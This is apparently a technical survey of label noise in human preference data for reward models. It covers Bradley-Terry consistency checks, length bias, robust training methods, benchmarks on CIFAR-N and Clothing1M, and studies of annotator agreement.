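Neighbours are hard to find among pairs of texts, but the Bradley-Terry model links any two comparisons that share a response, because it gives that response the same score in both. This rules out many combinations of recorded probabilities, so some kinds of label error produce detectable inconsistencies. Other methods allow a few labels to be wrong in any way and assume that the rest follow the model.

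### Score gaps that must add up

Bradley-Terry log-odds are differences between scores, so the log-odds for A over B and for B over C add up to those for A over C. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) show that, conversely, the Bradley-Terry formula follows if log-odds add up this way for every three items. They credit the argument to a 1955 paper by I. J. Good.

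Uniform flips break the sum. Suppose A scores 1 more than B, B scores 1 more than C, and 10% of labels flip:

| Comparison | Score gap | Probability without flips | Recorded probability | Recorded log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.731 | 0.685 | 0.78 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.731 | 0.685 | 0.78 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.881 | 0.805 | 1.42 |

The first two log-odds add up to 1.55, but the third is only 1.42, because flips compress wide gaps more than narrow ones.

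The flip rate ρ can even be calculated from these three probabilities, since the only other unknowns are the two score gaps. Let a, b and c be the amounts by which the recorded probabilities for A over B, B over C and A over C exceed one half. Undoing the flips divides each amount by 1 − 2ρ. The corrected log-odds add up only if

(½ − ρ)² = abc / (a + b − c).

Here the right-hand side is 0.16, so ρ is either 0.1 or 0.9, and the learner must again assume that ρ is below one half. The three scores must also all differ. If two are equal, the log-odds add up regardless of the flip rate, and the formula becomes 0/0.

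A mismatch of 0.14 is so small that putting it two standard errors from zero takes about 3,300 labels for each of the three pairs. A learner with fewer labels per pair has to pool them through a model that predicts scores. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, did this with 3,504 labels from experts who compared the electronic structures of crystals. Most of their pairs had only one label. They trained a network to score crystals and estimated that about 5% of the labels were reversed. They based this estimate on comparisons outside the training data because the network fitted its training labels almost perfectly, which hid the errors in them.

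A dataset for language models may have only two responses to each prompt. It then contains no triples to check, and any estimate depends on how well the reward model relates the scores of responses to different prompts.

### Mismatches without mistakes

Log-odds can also fail to add up when every label is correct. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) notes that such failures are common, for example in sports, where one team may beat a second, the second a third, and the third the first. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) uses an equivalent condition that the chance of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A should equal the chance of all three opposite results. Flipping labels at a uniform rate below one half makes those chances unequal but never changes which response wins the majority. If the majority preferences form a cycle, such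 flips cannot fully explain it, and a single score per response is probably the wrong model.

Differences in taste can produce the same distribution of labels as random flips. If half the annotators follow Bradley-Terry and the other half like all the responses equally and pick at random, their pooled labels have the same distribution as the first half's labels would if each were flipped with probability 0.25, although nobody has chosen against their own preference.

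The estimate is also sensitive to the exact shape of the curve that turns score gaps into probabilities. Hamilton and colleagues describe an older alternative, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which uses the normal distribution and usually fits about as well. Suppose annotators follow that model, prefer A to B and B to C 73% of the time each, and then flip 10% of their labels. The formula above would give a flip rate of about 7%.

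### A length bonus adds up perfectly

Now suppose annotators make no random errors but treat long responses as if they scored 1 point higher. Responses A and C are short, with true scores of 2 and 0. B is long, with a true score of 1.5, which annotators treat as 2.5. The recorded log-odds are 0.5 for B over A, 2 for A over C, and 2.5 for B over C.

These add up exactly, so the formula gives a flip rate of zero. Yet annotators choose B over A 62% of the time, when B is truly better only 38% of the time. Even if they always record B when B is better, they must record B in 39% of cases where A is better. More comparisons of the same kind would only measure the biased scores more precisely.

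Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for language models that act as judges, and the same algebra applies to people. If any amount is added to the scores of all long responses and subtracted from the length bonus, the probability of every choice stays the same. In each of 48 sets of judgements, the researchers changed the assumed bonus, refitted the scores, and found that the model fitted equally well. The largest sets had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest but gave no more information about the bonus.

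The length-biased annotators of the earlier examples, with flip rates of 0.05 and 0.35, are easier to catch because their bias does not amount to adding a constant bonus to the score of every long response. Suppose A is long, B and C are short, A and B have equal scores, and C scores 2 less. If these annotators make no errors between responses of equal length, the log-odds are 0.62 for A over B, 2 for B over C, and 1.98 for A over C. With one score per response, the log-odds for A over C would be the sum of the other two, 2.62. A developer would see from the mismatch that something was wrong, but not that length was the cause.

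Some statistical models separate length from quality, but only under a further assumption. *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (2022) splits each score into a part that known features predict and a remainder that must be uncorrelated with those features. If length is the feature, the model counts anything that rises with length, including real quality, as an effect of length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues tried a similar correction on machine-written summaries, where people had rated longer ones higher. With the correction, the share of the best summaries that the method found fell from 52% to 43%.

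Knowing who gave each label solves part of the problem. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) give each annotator a separate bonus for a chosen attribute, such as length. They prove that the labels determine the differences between annotators' bonuses, as long as shared comparisons of long and short responses link all the annotators, directly or through others. The labels do not determine the average bonus. Two annotators with bonuses of 0.5 and 1.5 make the same choices as two with bonuses of −0.5 and 0.5 if the true quality of the long responses is 1 point higher in the second case. They call the choice between such explanations normative. If the true preference is that of the population, and people like long answers on reflection, there may be no bias to remove.

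This choice matters in the crystal study, where ten experts judged the same 200 pairs. Okabe and colleagues compared the experts' choices with a numerical score that the researchers had designed. In 44 of the 45 pairings of experts, the two disagreed with each other less often than they would have if each had departed from the score independently. The researchers conclude that the experts share a criterion that the score misses. They may well be right, but a shared bias would produce the same pattern, and the estimated 5% of reversed labels would not include errors from that bias.

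### Changing length alone, and trusted labels

A developer can measure the bonus by asking annotators to compare two versions of one response that differ only in length. The versions have the same true score, so the recorded log-odds equal the bonus. If the bonus is 1, the longer version wins 73% of the time, and about 490 labels are enough to estimate it to within 0.2 with 95% confidence.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested this design by writing a terse and an elaborate version of each answer. The judgements still contained no information about the bonus when their model scored the two versions separately. When the model gave both versions one shared score, the judgements provided evidence for a particular value of the bonus, and this evidence grew as the researchers added answers.

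It is hard to change a response's length without changing its quality, since an extra paragraph may contain a useful example. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal edits of a single attribute intractable and uses a language model to write approximate ones. *DynaCF* (2026) shortens wordy responses and rejects an edit if it keeps too few of the original words. The limit is stricter for mathematics and code, but even a strict limit could miss the deletion of a crucial "not".

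*JudgmentBench* (2026) used a looser edit with human annotators. Researchers regenerated the weaker response in 300 pairs to reverse which response was longer, then asked annotators to judge the pairs again. They estimate that about 66% of the annotators' original above-chance preference for the better response was associated with length. They caution that this need not be bias, because length and quality may be inherently linked.

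A trusted subset can measure the bonus without any editing. If annotators choose the long and short responses in a pair equally often and the bonus is 1, a trusted judge should prefer the short response 73% of the time, so about 490 trusted labels on such pairs again measure the bonus to within 0.2. That is far fewer than the 7,900 needed earlier for 32 separate flip rates, because the Bradley-Terry model leaves only one number to estimate. The reduction is smaller if the bonus varies with the topic or with the difference in length.

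Deciding whether to correct for length at all takes even fewer trusted labels. Xu, Zeng and colleagues apply a correction only if the corrected scores agree with the trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ones do. With ten trusted comparisons, this rule allowed no corrections in 6,000 trials on data where length was a legitimate sign of quality. Where correction would have helped, the rule allowed it in only 59% of cases, even with 40 trusted comparisons.

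### A few arbitrary errors

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, make no assumption about what causes errors, only that errors are rare. They add a perturbation δ_i to the log-odds of comparison i, which become

r_w − r_l + δ_i,

where r_w and r_l are the scores of the recorded winner and loser. Most perturbations are zero. The others can take any value up to a fixed limit, even if someone chooses them to mislead the learner.

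With a free perturbation for every comparison, the model could explain any label without using the scores. Bukharin and colleagues therefore charge for each one. For every comparison, training minimises

−log σ(r_w − r_l + δ_i) + λ|δ_i|,

where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve and λ sets the price. This type of penalty, familiar from the statistical method Lasso, sets most perturbations to exactly zero. If λ is 0.6, for instance, a comparison gets a perturbation only when the recorded winner scores at least 0.41 less than the loser. If it scores 3 less, the perturbation is about 2.6.

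The penalty limits how hard one surprising label can pull on the scores. In ordinary training, the pull equals the probability the model gives to the opposite choice, which is 0.95 when the scores favor that choice by 3. The perturbation caps the pull at λ, which is 0.6 here.

Their theorem covers a finite set of prompts and responses with bounded scores. If s of the n comparisons have perturbations and there are d different prompt-response pairs, the average squared error in the score gaps is, with high probability, at most

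(4/γ²) × (4s + C₀d) / n.

C₀ is a constant, and γ, which is at most ¼, decreases as the limits on scores and perturbations rise. When s is no larger than d, the error shrinks at the same rate as with clean data.

The bound approaches zero only if the corrupted share s/n does. If 1% of comparisons are corrupted no matter how many the developer collects, the bound never falls below 2.56, which allows a typical error of 1.6 in a score gap. A constant flip rate of 5%, like the one in the crystal study, is therefore not rare enough for the bound to approach zero.

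The theorem sets λ to 1 in the notation above. At that value, any nonzero perturbation increases the penalty more than it reduces the loss, so every fitted perturbation is zero and the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training with bounded scores. The theorem therefore shows that ordinary training can tolerate rare, bounded corruption, but not that the penalty improves on ordinary training or that the method finds the corrupted labels. In experiments the method flagged 1.2% of comparisons in a dialogue dataset and 10.8% in a summarisation dataset, but those shares depend on the choice of λ.

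*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses a blunter method, which discards a fixed fraction of the comparisons and keeps the ones the model can fit best. Both methods look for labels that conflict with the scores. Xu, Xiong and colleagues had already developed this idea for rankings in *Robust Statistical Ranking* (2014). They split comparison data into a part that score differences can explain and a part made of inconsistent loops, and they search for outliers only in the second part. A single loop of three comparisons can't show which one is wrong, but other loops that share one of the three can narrow it down. They prove that this method finds the outliers if the outliers are large enough and the compared pairs are chosen at random.

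A search for inconsistent loops can't detect a constant length bonus, because the bonus doesn't create any. The bonus also isn't rare, since it affects every comparison between a long response and a short one. The sparsity penalty then favours the wrong explanation. Suppose that 5,000 of 10,000 comparisons pair a long response with a short one, and the bonus is 1. The true scores with 5,000 perturbations of size 1 fit the labels exactly as well as the biased scores with no perturbations. The penalty is 5,000λ for the first explanation and zero for the second, so training settles on the biased scores.

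### Reliable patterns with a few exceptions

Some errors can be detected only with labels from several annotators. Nguyen and colleagues assume that each annotator flips labels at constant rates on most examples, and that a minority of examples confuse annotators in ways those rates do not describe. Their model does not require Bradley-Terry scores.

For shuffled comparisons, constant rates mean that each annotator has a single flip rate. If the rate is 0.1 for the first annotator and 0.2 for the second, their probabilities of recording A are 0.1 + 0.8η and 0.2 + 0.6η. On a graph with one annotator on each axis, every ordinary comparison lies on a line from (0.1, 0.2), where B is certainly preferred, to (0.9, 0.8), where A is certainly preferred. A comparison at (0.9, 0.3) is off the line, so it must be an exception.

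With one annotator, there is no line for exceptions to depart from. Nguyen and colleagues show that the learner can then still arrive at a solution with flip rates of zero and no exceptions, even under the assumption that exceptions are rare. This same solution is why smoothness alone is not enough.

Their proofs for several annotators do not need everyone to label every example, but they do have conditions:

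a) Exceptions make up no more than half of the examples, and the learner has an upper limit on their number. If the limit is too high, the method also flags some ordinary examples.

b) Every exception is far enough off the line for the learner to distinguish it from estimation error.

c) The ordinary examples include near-anchor points for each label, and each label has a specialist, an annotator who records it almost exactly when it is true. With two labels, a specialist in one is a specialist in both, so this means one annotator who hardly ever errs on ordinary comparisons.

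Given enough labels, the method then finds the exceptions and estimates η and the flip rates, though it may swap the two labels.

A second theorem does not require the specialist. It applies to the solution that, among those that fit, has the shortest line covering the ordinary examples, and it requires the examples to be sufficiently spread out instead of requiring anchor points. For two labels, this requirement is no easier to meet, because the shortest line has the right ends only if some comparisons lie at those ends, and those comparisons are anchor points.

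Condition (b) is the doubtful one for human preferences. Suppose that A is certainly better, but B's confident tone misleads both annotators, who record A with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.35. That point is on the line, exactly where an ordinary comparison with η = 0.25 would be, so the method treats B as probably better. Nguyen and colleagues argue that adding annotators makes exceptions less likely to fall on the line. This is reasonable if each annotator is confused in a different way. But if they all judge by the same length-biased scores and then make errors at their own constant rates, every comparison stays on the line, however many annotators there are, and the method recovers the biased preference as η.

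## Tests on image and text datasets whose true labels are known

To test these methods in practice, researchers need data with both wrong labels and true ones. They can add *planted noise* to clean labels, flipping some by a rule they choose, or they can collect mistakes that people made. Methods that outperform others on planted noise sometimes lose that advantage on human errors, because a planted rule can match a method's assumption much better than human errors do.

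### Errors planted to fit the theorem

Menon and colleagues tested Isotron, Kalai and Sastry's algorithm, on handwritten digits with artificially added boundary-consistent noise. The tasks were to tell 6 from 7 in the MNIST dataset and 0 from 9 in the USPS dataset. They fitted a straight boundary to the true labels and removed every digit that lay too close to it or on the wrong side. They then flipped labels with a probability that fell with distance from the boundary. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled digits, averaged over 25 repetitions, for Isotron and for ridge regression, a standard linear method.

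| Dataset | Labels flipped | Ridge regression | Isotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16.0% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| MNIST | 30.0% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | 39.5% | 82.6% | 87.7% |
| MNIST | 44.6% | 68.7% | 80.9% |
| USPS | 11.8% | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| USPS | 26.6% | 89.9% | 92.4% |
| USPS | 43.8% | 61.9% | 64.7% |

Isotron's 12-point lead at the highest noise level on MNIST is about four standard errors. Its 3-point lead on USPS is less than one. (The paper's formula implies fewer flips as its noise parameter α rises, but its results list more, so the flip percentages are the safer guide.)

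The planted rule satisfies the assumption being tested, because the flip rate depends only on the weighted sum that separates the digits, falls with distance from the boundary, and is the same for both labels. The experiment confirms that Isotron works with a limited amount of data when its assumption holds, but it is not evidence that people make mistakes this way. A harder test would have planted errors that do not depend on the boundary, for example by mislabelling every 7 written with a crossbar.

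### Part-dependent noise, and what "50% noise" means

Xia and colleagues tested their part-dependent method on three image datasets and a collection of texts in 20 categories. They gave each example its own flip rate, drawn at random around a target such as 30%. If a label flipped, the wrong class it changed to depended on the example's features. The table compares their method with ordinary training and with the best of nine other methods for noisy labels.

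| Dataset | Target flip rate | Ordinary training | Best other method | Part-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10% | 88.5% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| | 50% | 51.4% | 69.0% | 76.0% |
| SVHN (digits) | 10% | 90.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| | 50% | 48.0% | 49.0% | 58.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 10% | 74.5% | 77.0% | 79.0% |
| | 50% | 38.9% | 44.7% | 54.0% |
| NEWS (text) | 10% | 69.6% | 70.7% | 71.9% |
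| | 50% | 54.8% | 59.3% | 62.8% |

This test is less circular than the one with digits because the planted transition matrices are not weighted sums of a few part matrices. But similar examples still tend to receive similar wrong labels, which helps any method that shares error rates between similar examples.

The gains also depended on how the method used its estimates. The figures in the table come from a version that reweights the training examples. When Xia and colleagues instead used the part-dependent matrices to correct the network's predictions, accuracy on the texts at 50% noise was 54.2%, slightly below that of ordinary training.

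The planted rule has a more serious limitation for comparisons. With two labels there is only one wrong label to choose, so the features have no effect and the rule flips labels at random at about the target rate. An experiment that planted noise this way in preference data would not test instance-dependent noise.

To create label errors, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, train a network on clean labels and average its predictions over training. For each example, they find the wrong class with the highest average probability. They then rank the examples by that probability and change the labels of the top share, such as 20%, to the wrong class they found. The example therefore completely determines whether its label is wrong. With two labels, the flip rate would be 1 for the hardest examples and 0 for the rest, which violates any assumption that caps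 the flip rate below one half.

Networks fitted these errors more easily than uniform flips at the same overall rate, and the networks' best accuracy on clean test data was lower. Results reported at "40% instance-dependent noise" in two papers can therefore come from problems of quite different difficulty.

### How often neighbours share a label

Clusterability is easier to check directly, since with the true labels one can count how often an image and its two nearest neighbours all have the same label. Zhu, Song and Liu did this for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. They found the neighbours using features from networks trained on either clean labels or labels with deliberately added errors.

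| Labels used to train the features | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 20% wrong | 88–89% | 83–84% |
| 40% wrong | 78–80% | 65–68% |

The figures in the top row are less impressive than they look, because Zhu, Song and Liu measured agreement on the training images after the network had learned to reproduce nearly all of their labels. A network trained on clean labels has already grouped those images by true category. A developer who had clean labels for every image would also not need to estimate error rates. The lower rows are closer to the real situation, and there the assumption fails for between a tenth and a third of the images.

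The estimator still helped. When a rule based on one from Xia and colleagues made 60% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, ordinary training reached 60.3% accuracy. Correcting with one estimated matrix for the whole dataset raised this to 70.7%, and using 300 local matrices raised it to 77.4%. On CIFAR-100, the local matrices reached 49.8%, compared with 53.0% for the single matrix. Each CIFAR-100 matrix has 10,000 entries, and Zhu, Song and Liu suggest that neighbourhoods of 10,000 images were too small to estimate them well. All these accuracies are the highest reached on clean test labels during training, and a developer with only noisy labels could not identify when that happened.

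### Weaker features, including text

The estimator may work unusually well on images. Zhu, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Beyond Images*, applied it to four text datasets, with features from BERT, a pretrained language model. They added class-dependent noise, so flip rates did not vary between examples of the same class. The estimator still did badly on some of the datasets.

Jigsaw, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, is the clearest case for our purposes because it has two labels. With two labels, the paper's error measure is the average mistake in the two estimated flip rates. When the planted rate averaged about 11%, the estimates were off by 14 percentage points, more than the rate itself. They were off by 11 points at a rate of 20% and by 5 points at 40%. On seven tabular datasets, also with two labels, the average mistake ranged from 1 to 17 points.

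The worst results came from Yelp reviews, where the label is a rating from one to five stars. The error was 0.41 at the lowest noise level, compared with 0.13 for news articles sorted by topic and about 0.05 in earlier work on CIFAR-10. Zhu, Wang and Liu suspect that the original ratings were noisy before they added any noise. Two reviews with almost the same wording could also give four and five stars without either rating being a mistake. Star ratings are probably the most like preferences of the labels in these datasets, since they record a judgement of quality rather than a topic.

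Zhu, Wang and Liu improved the estimates by removing correlations between features and giving less weight to features that carry little information about the recorded labels. At the lowest noise level, this cut the error from 14 to 10 points on Jigsaw and from 0.076 to 0.025 on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, but only from 0.41 to 0.37 on Yelp. Their justification for basing the weights on recorded labels assumes class-dependent noise. If annotators favoured long responses, length would carry a lot of information about the recorded labels, so the method would give it more weight when looking for neighbours.

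### Errors that people made

Clothing1M contains a million photographs in 14 categories, labeled from the surrounding text on shopping sites. Chen and colleagues tested whether class-dependent noise could explain the labeling errors. If it could, a photograph would help a network determine the true category, but not whether the label was wrong. Using a subset with corrected labels, they calculated that under class-dependent noise, any network would have to disagree with at least 38.2% of the recorded labels.

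Chen and colleagues trained a network on half of the photographs and compared its predictions with the recorded labels of the other half. The predictions differed from only 16.1% of those labels, so the network must have learned to predict many of the labeling errors from the photographs. They calculated that class-dependent noise would produce such a result with a probability below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰. This calculation uses the 38.2% label error rate as if it were exact, although it is an estimate, and near-copies of a photograph in both halves may have helped the network. Still, the 22-point gap between the two rates is hard to explain by class-dependent noise.

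Wei, Zhu and colleagues collected human errors more systematically in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. To create CIFAR-10N, they paid three crowdworkers to label each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Each set of labels was wrong for 17% to 18% of images, and taking the majority of the three reduced this to 9%. They also built a "worst" set by using a wrong label wherever at least one worker had given one, which made 40.2% of the labels wrong. The mistakes in this set are real human errors, but their rate is artificial because selecting them requires the true labels.

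In the published figures, all three workers labeled 59.8% of images correctly. If their mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every image, that would have been 55.8%. So some images received a disproportionate share of the errors, though this could partly reflect whole categories that are harder than others. All three workers agreed on 60.3% of images, so they chose the same wrong label for only about 0.5%.

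To check whether labeling errors differ within a category, Wei and colleagues divided each category's images into five clusters of similar images. The pattern of wrong human labels varied much more between clusters than the pattern produced by synthetic class-dependent noise with the same average matrix (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). Their ten repetitions reused the same human labels, so the evidence is weaker than that p-value implies, but it agrees with the result for Clothing1M.

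Human errors also lowered accuracy more than planted ones. On the worst set, ordinary training reached 77.7% accuracy, 9.0 points less than with planted noise that had the same average matrix. Correcting the loss with a single matrix gave 79.8%, 7.1 points less than with planted noise. The difference was only 0.3 points for Divide-Mix, which sets aside labels that look wrong and trains on those images as if they were unlabelled. It reached 92.6%, although it also uses two networks and extra ways of varying the images. On CIFAR-100, most methods did about equally well with human and planted errors.

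The part-dependent method beat the best alternative by 9 points under heavy planted noise, but it lost most of that advantage when the errors were human. On Clothing1M, Xia and colleagues report 71.7% accuracy, against 71.0% for the best method that uses one matrix. Zhu, Song and Liu ran it on a separate set of human labels for CIFAR-10, where it reached 85.9%, below the 86.8% of a simple correction with one matrix. Their own estimator reached 90.6%, and Co-teaching, which trains two networks and does not estimate T(x), reached 90.4%. Zhu, Song and Liu were promoting a rival method, so they may not have tuned the part-dependent method as carefully as its inventors would.

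### A strong result with no correction

Zhu and colleagues, whose theory of relative signal strength supports ignoring the noise, tested that approach on the same human labels. They fitted an ordinary linear classifier to the noisy labels, using features from DINOv2, a large image model pretrained without labels. They compared the classifier with the leading methods on the CIFAR-N leaderboard in May 2024, of which ProMix was the strongest.

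| Human labels | Wrong labels | ProMix | Linear classifier, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three | 9.0% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 17.2% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40.2% | 96.3% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 73.8% | 83.2% |

The uncorrected classifier was the most accurate on every set except the worst. Much of its lead presumably comes from DINOv2, which was trained on far more images than CIFAR contains. Zhu and colleagues found that the quality of the features determined accuracy, while the linear classifier made the result robust to noise. When they instead trained a whole network on the noisy labels, its accuracy fell steadily as label errors increased.

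These scores are too old to rank current methods, but they still show that on photographs, good features and a simple treatment of errors can do better than a detailed model of how the errors arise. Class-dependent noise is still the standard assumption in 2026.

### From ten categories to two responses

That lesson may not carry over to comparisons, partly because they have only two labels. When Zhu and colleagues flipped the labels of MNIST digits uniformly among ten classes, accuracy stayed high until about 90% of the labels were wrong, because up to that point the correct label was still more common than any single wrong one. In their two-class simulation, accuracy collapsed at 50%. A method's success with 60% errors on CIFAR-10 is therefore not evidence that it would work at a similar error rate on comparisons.

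Image datasets also use the same categories for every example. The workers who labelled CIFAR-10 often confused trucks with cars, and a single transition matrix can describe that confusion and help correct it. When the order of the responses in each comparison is shuffled, a single matrix contains only one flip rate, and correcting for it never changes which response is ranked higher.

The lack of categories also affects whether pretrained features help. A model can learn to group photographs of cats without any labels because a cat is a cat whatever it appears next to, but a response can be better in one comparison and worse in the next. No experiment on CIFAR shows that pretrained features would group comparisons by which response is better, and the Yelp results give some reason to doubt that they would.

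Even some image labels are a matter of choice. In CIFAR-100, a photograph of a man holding a flatfish is officially labeled "flatfish", but Wei and colleagues found that workers tended to answer "man". This counts as an error, although the photograph shows both. Such cases are exceptions among photographs, but with preference comparisons a developer always has to decide whose preference counts before measuring an error rate.

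Chen and colleagues' test needs no categories and would work on comparisons. Suppose a trusted subset shows that 30% of recorded choices are wrong. If every comparison had the same flip rate, no model could correctly predict more than 70% of the recorded choices for new prompts. Accuracy of 80% would therefore prove that the errors depend on the comparison. Accuracy of 65% would be inconclusive, since the model might just be weak.

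## Observed human errors on near ties, long responses and persuasive style

Preference datasets rarely include known correct answers, so developers cannot count annotators' mistakes directly. Instead, they usually measure how often two annotators choose the same response. Estimating a flip rate from this agreement rate requires many of the same assumptions as the theorems, and the few studies in which the correct answer is known cast doubt on some of those assumptions.

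### What an agreement rate can reveal

Suppose every comparison has one right answer, and annotators err independently at the same rate ρ whichever response is better. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = (1 − ρ)² + ρ²,

which gives

ρ = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2.

If they agree on 65% of comparisons, ρ is about 0.23. The first equation has a second solution, 0.77, because people who are wrong 77% of the time agree with each other as often as people who are wrong 23% of the time. An agreement rate therefore can't show that error rates stay below one half.

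If annotators' errors may be correlated, the range is much wider, and their average error rate could be anywhere from 17.5% to 82.5%. When two annotators disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so 35% disagreement adds 17.5 percentage points to their average error rate. The rest comes from comparisons where both are wrong, which could be anywhere from none to all of the 65% on which they agree.

There may also be no right answer. In many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined, people were reporting their own considered tastes. If those tastes split 77–23, two people would agree about 65% of the time without either making a mistake.

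*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an agreement rate of 72.6% for InstructGPT's annotators. Either a uniform flip rate of 16% or an 84–16 split in taste on every comparison would explain this figure. The length-biased annotators of the earlier examples, with flip rates of 5% and 35%, would agree almost as often, 72.5% of the time, if the longer response were better in half of the comparisons. Their average error rate would be 20%, higher than the 16% that the formula gives, and the agreement rate would not show that their errors favour length.

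Screening InstructGPT's annotators, as described earlier, also makes them agree more with each other, whether or not the researchers' preferences are the right target.

Some dataset papers report annotator agreement only after discarding the ratings that disagree most. For Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* (2024), up to five people rated each response, and the researchers kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most. This and other steps raised Cohen's kappa for helpfulness, which measures agreement beyond chance, from 0.465 to 0.706. If people were instead choosing between A and B, keeping the three most similar of five votes would always produce perfect agreement, even if the votes were random, because at least three of the five must match.

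### Close pairs and clear ones

If label noise is boundary-consistent, people should make more errors when two responses are close in quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, measured how often its researchers agreed with one another on different kinds of pairs. The hardest pairs were two summaries from the same trained model, and the easiest were a summary from an earlier model and one written by a person.

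*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) grouped pairs of responses by how strongly people said they preferred one. Participants compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 judgements without seeing their earlier choices. The last column below is calculated with the formula above.

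| Who judged, and what | Agreement | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers, hardest summaries | about 65% | 23% |
| Two researchers, easiest summaries | about 80% | 11% |
| Same person twice, "slightly better" at first | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 29% |
| Same person twice, "much better" at first | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 15% |

Both studies found less agreement on closer pairs, but the evidence from the second is weak. Its 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which did not count as agreement. Some of the apparent reversals may have been changes to a tie, so the flip rates implied by this study are probably too high.

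These results support boundary consistency only if each comparison has a right answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people agree less on close pairs even when nobody makes a mistake. Score gaps of 1.2 and 2.1 would produce agreement of 65% and 80% even if both flip rates were zero.

Errors seem to be rare when one response is obviously worse. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) included some pairs in which one response answered a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated that response lower more than 97% of the time. Hardly anyone truly prefers such a response, so the exceptions are presumably errors, and the flip rate on these pairs is below 3%.

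The OpenAI project also provides a rough check on how unevenly errors are spread. Its paid annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. On pairs that enough of them had judged, a single annotator matched a researcher's choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three matched it 77% of the time. If researchers and annotators had the same flip rate on every pair, the majority would match 78% of the time. If everyone were always right on 44% of pairs and guessed on the rest, a single annotator would still match 72% of the time, but so would the majority. The observed 77% is much closer to the first case, so flip rates may vary only moderately across these summaries, which fits agreement rates of 65% to 80%.

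Annotators' confidence also partly indicates how useful their labels are. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out. This suggests that low-confidence choices were right more often than wrong, at least as judged by the researchers' test labels.

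But stated strength is a poor measure of distance from a tie, because people use the words differently. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators from one company gave more strong judgements than those from another, who more often wrote "slightly better". The researchers suspect that the first company trained its staff to be decisive, though the two groups worked on different material, so the responses may also have differed. If the researchers are right, "slightly better" from the first company would mean a closer pair than it would from the second.

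Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators agreed more often when the two responses were more distinct, and that its reward models predicted the recorded choice more accurately when annotators had called a response "significantly better" than when they had called it "slightly better". The second finding does not show more human error near ties, because even a perfect model predicts recorded choices poorly when η̃ is close to one half, and η̃ is close to one half when preferences are evenly divided and everyone reports theirs correctly.

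*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) has a similar limitation. It found that scores from language models and reward models correlated less well with human ratings when annotators considered two responses similar in quality. Some of that drop would be expected anyway, because ratings that barely differ leave little variation for a score to correlate with.

Annotators disagree especially often about which of two arguments is more persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of annotators chose the same argument only 56% of the time. This would imply a flip rate of 33% if one argument were objectively more persuasive, but an argument can persuade one reader and not another. Annotators were more consistent when a language model had judged the arguments to be far apart in quality.

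### Length, formatting and order

Length could affect errors in two ways. Long responses may be more tiring to judge, as Xu and colleagues suggest, or annotators may favour the longer response, as in the earlier examples. Only the first effect is compatible with symmetric flips.

In the study by Hosking and colleagues, people rated longer responses higher, up to the length at which responses became repetitive. This pattern fits a preference for length better than it fits tiredness, which alone would make ratings less reliable without raising them. But the researchers did not vary length while keeping content the same, so the longer responses may have contained more useful material. The experiment in *JudgmentBench* described earlier has the same problem.

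Annotators already mark down the longest, most repetitive responses, so a developer who subtracted a fixed bonus for length from every long response's score in a Bradley-Terry model would penalise those responses too much.

None of these studies varied headings, bullet points or bold text while keeping the words the same, so they cannot show whether formatting sways human choices in one direction.

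Response order seems less worrying for people. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how annotators read before they choose, found no tendency to favour the first or second response (p = 0.593). This is an average, so some annotators could still favour the first response and others the second. Shuffling the responses would protect against either habit.

In the same study, annotators who went back and forth between the responses at least twice disagreed with others more often (p = 0.002), while those who agreed re-read more often (p = 0.001). The researchers interpret the back-and-forth as indecision. Developers could therefore use it to look for close pairs without asking annotators how strongly they felt, although it does not show whether an indecisive annotator was wrong.

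Using model judges to measure such biases in people would be risky. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred ordinary personalised responses in 38.7% of comparisons and impersonal ones in 41.9%, with the rest tied. Language-model judges and reward models chose personalised responses much more often than participants, even though they had the same personal information. When participants had a clear preference, the basic model judge predicted it 59.6% of the time and the reward models averaged 58.8%, close to the accuracy of always guessing the more common choice.

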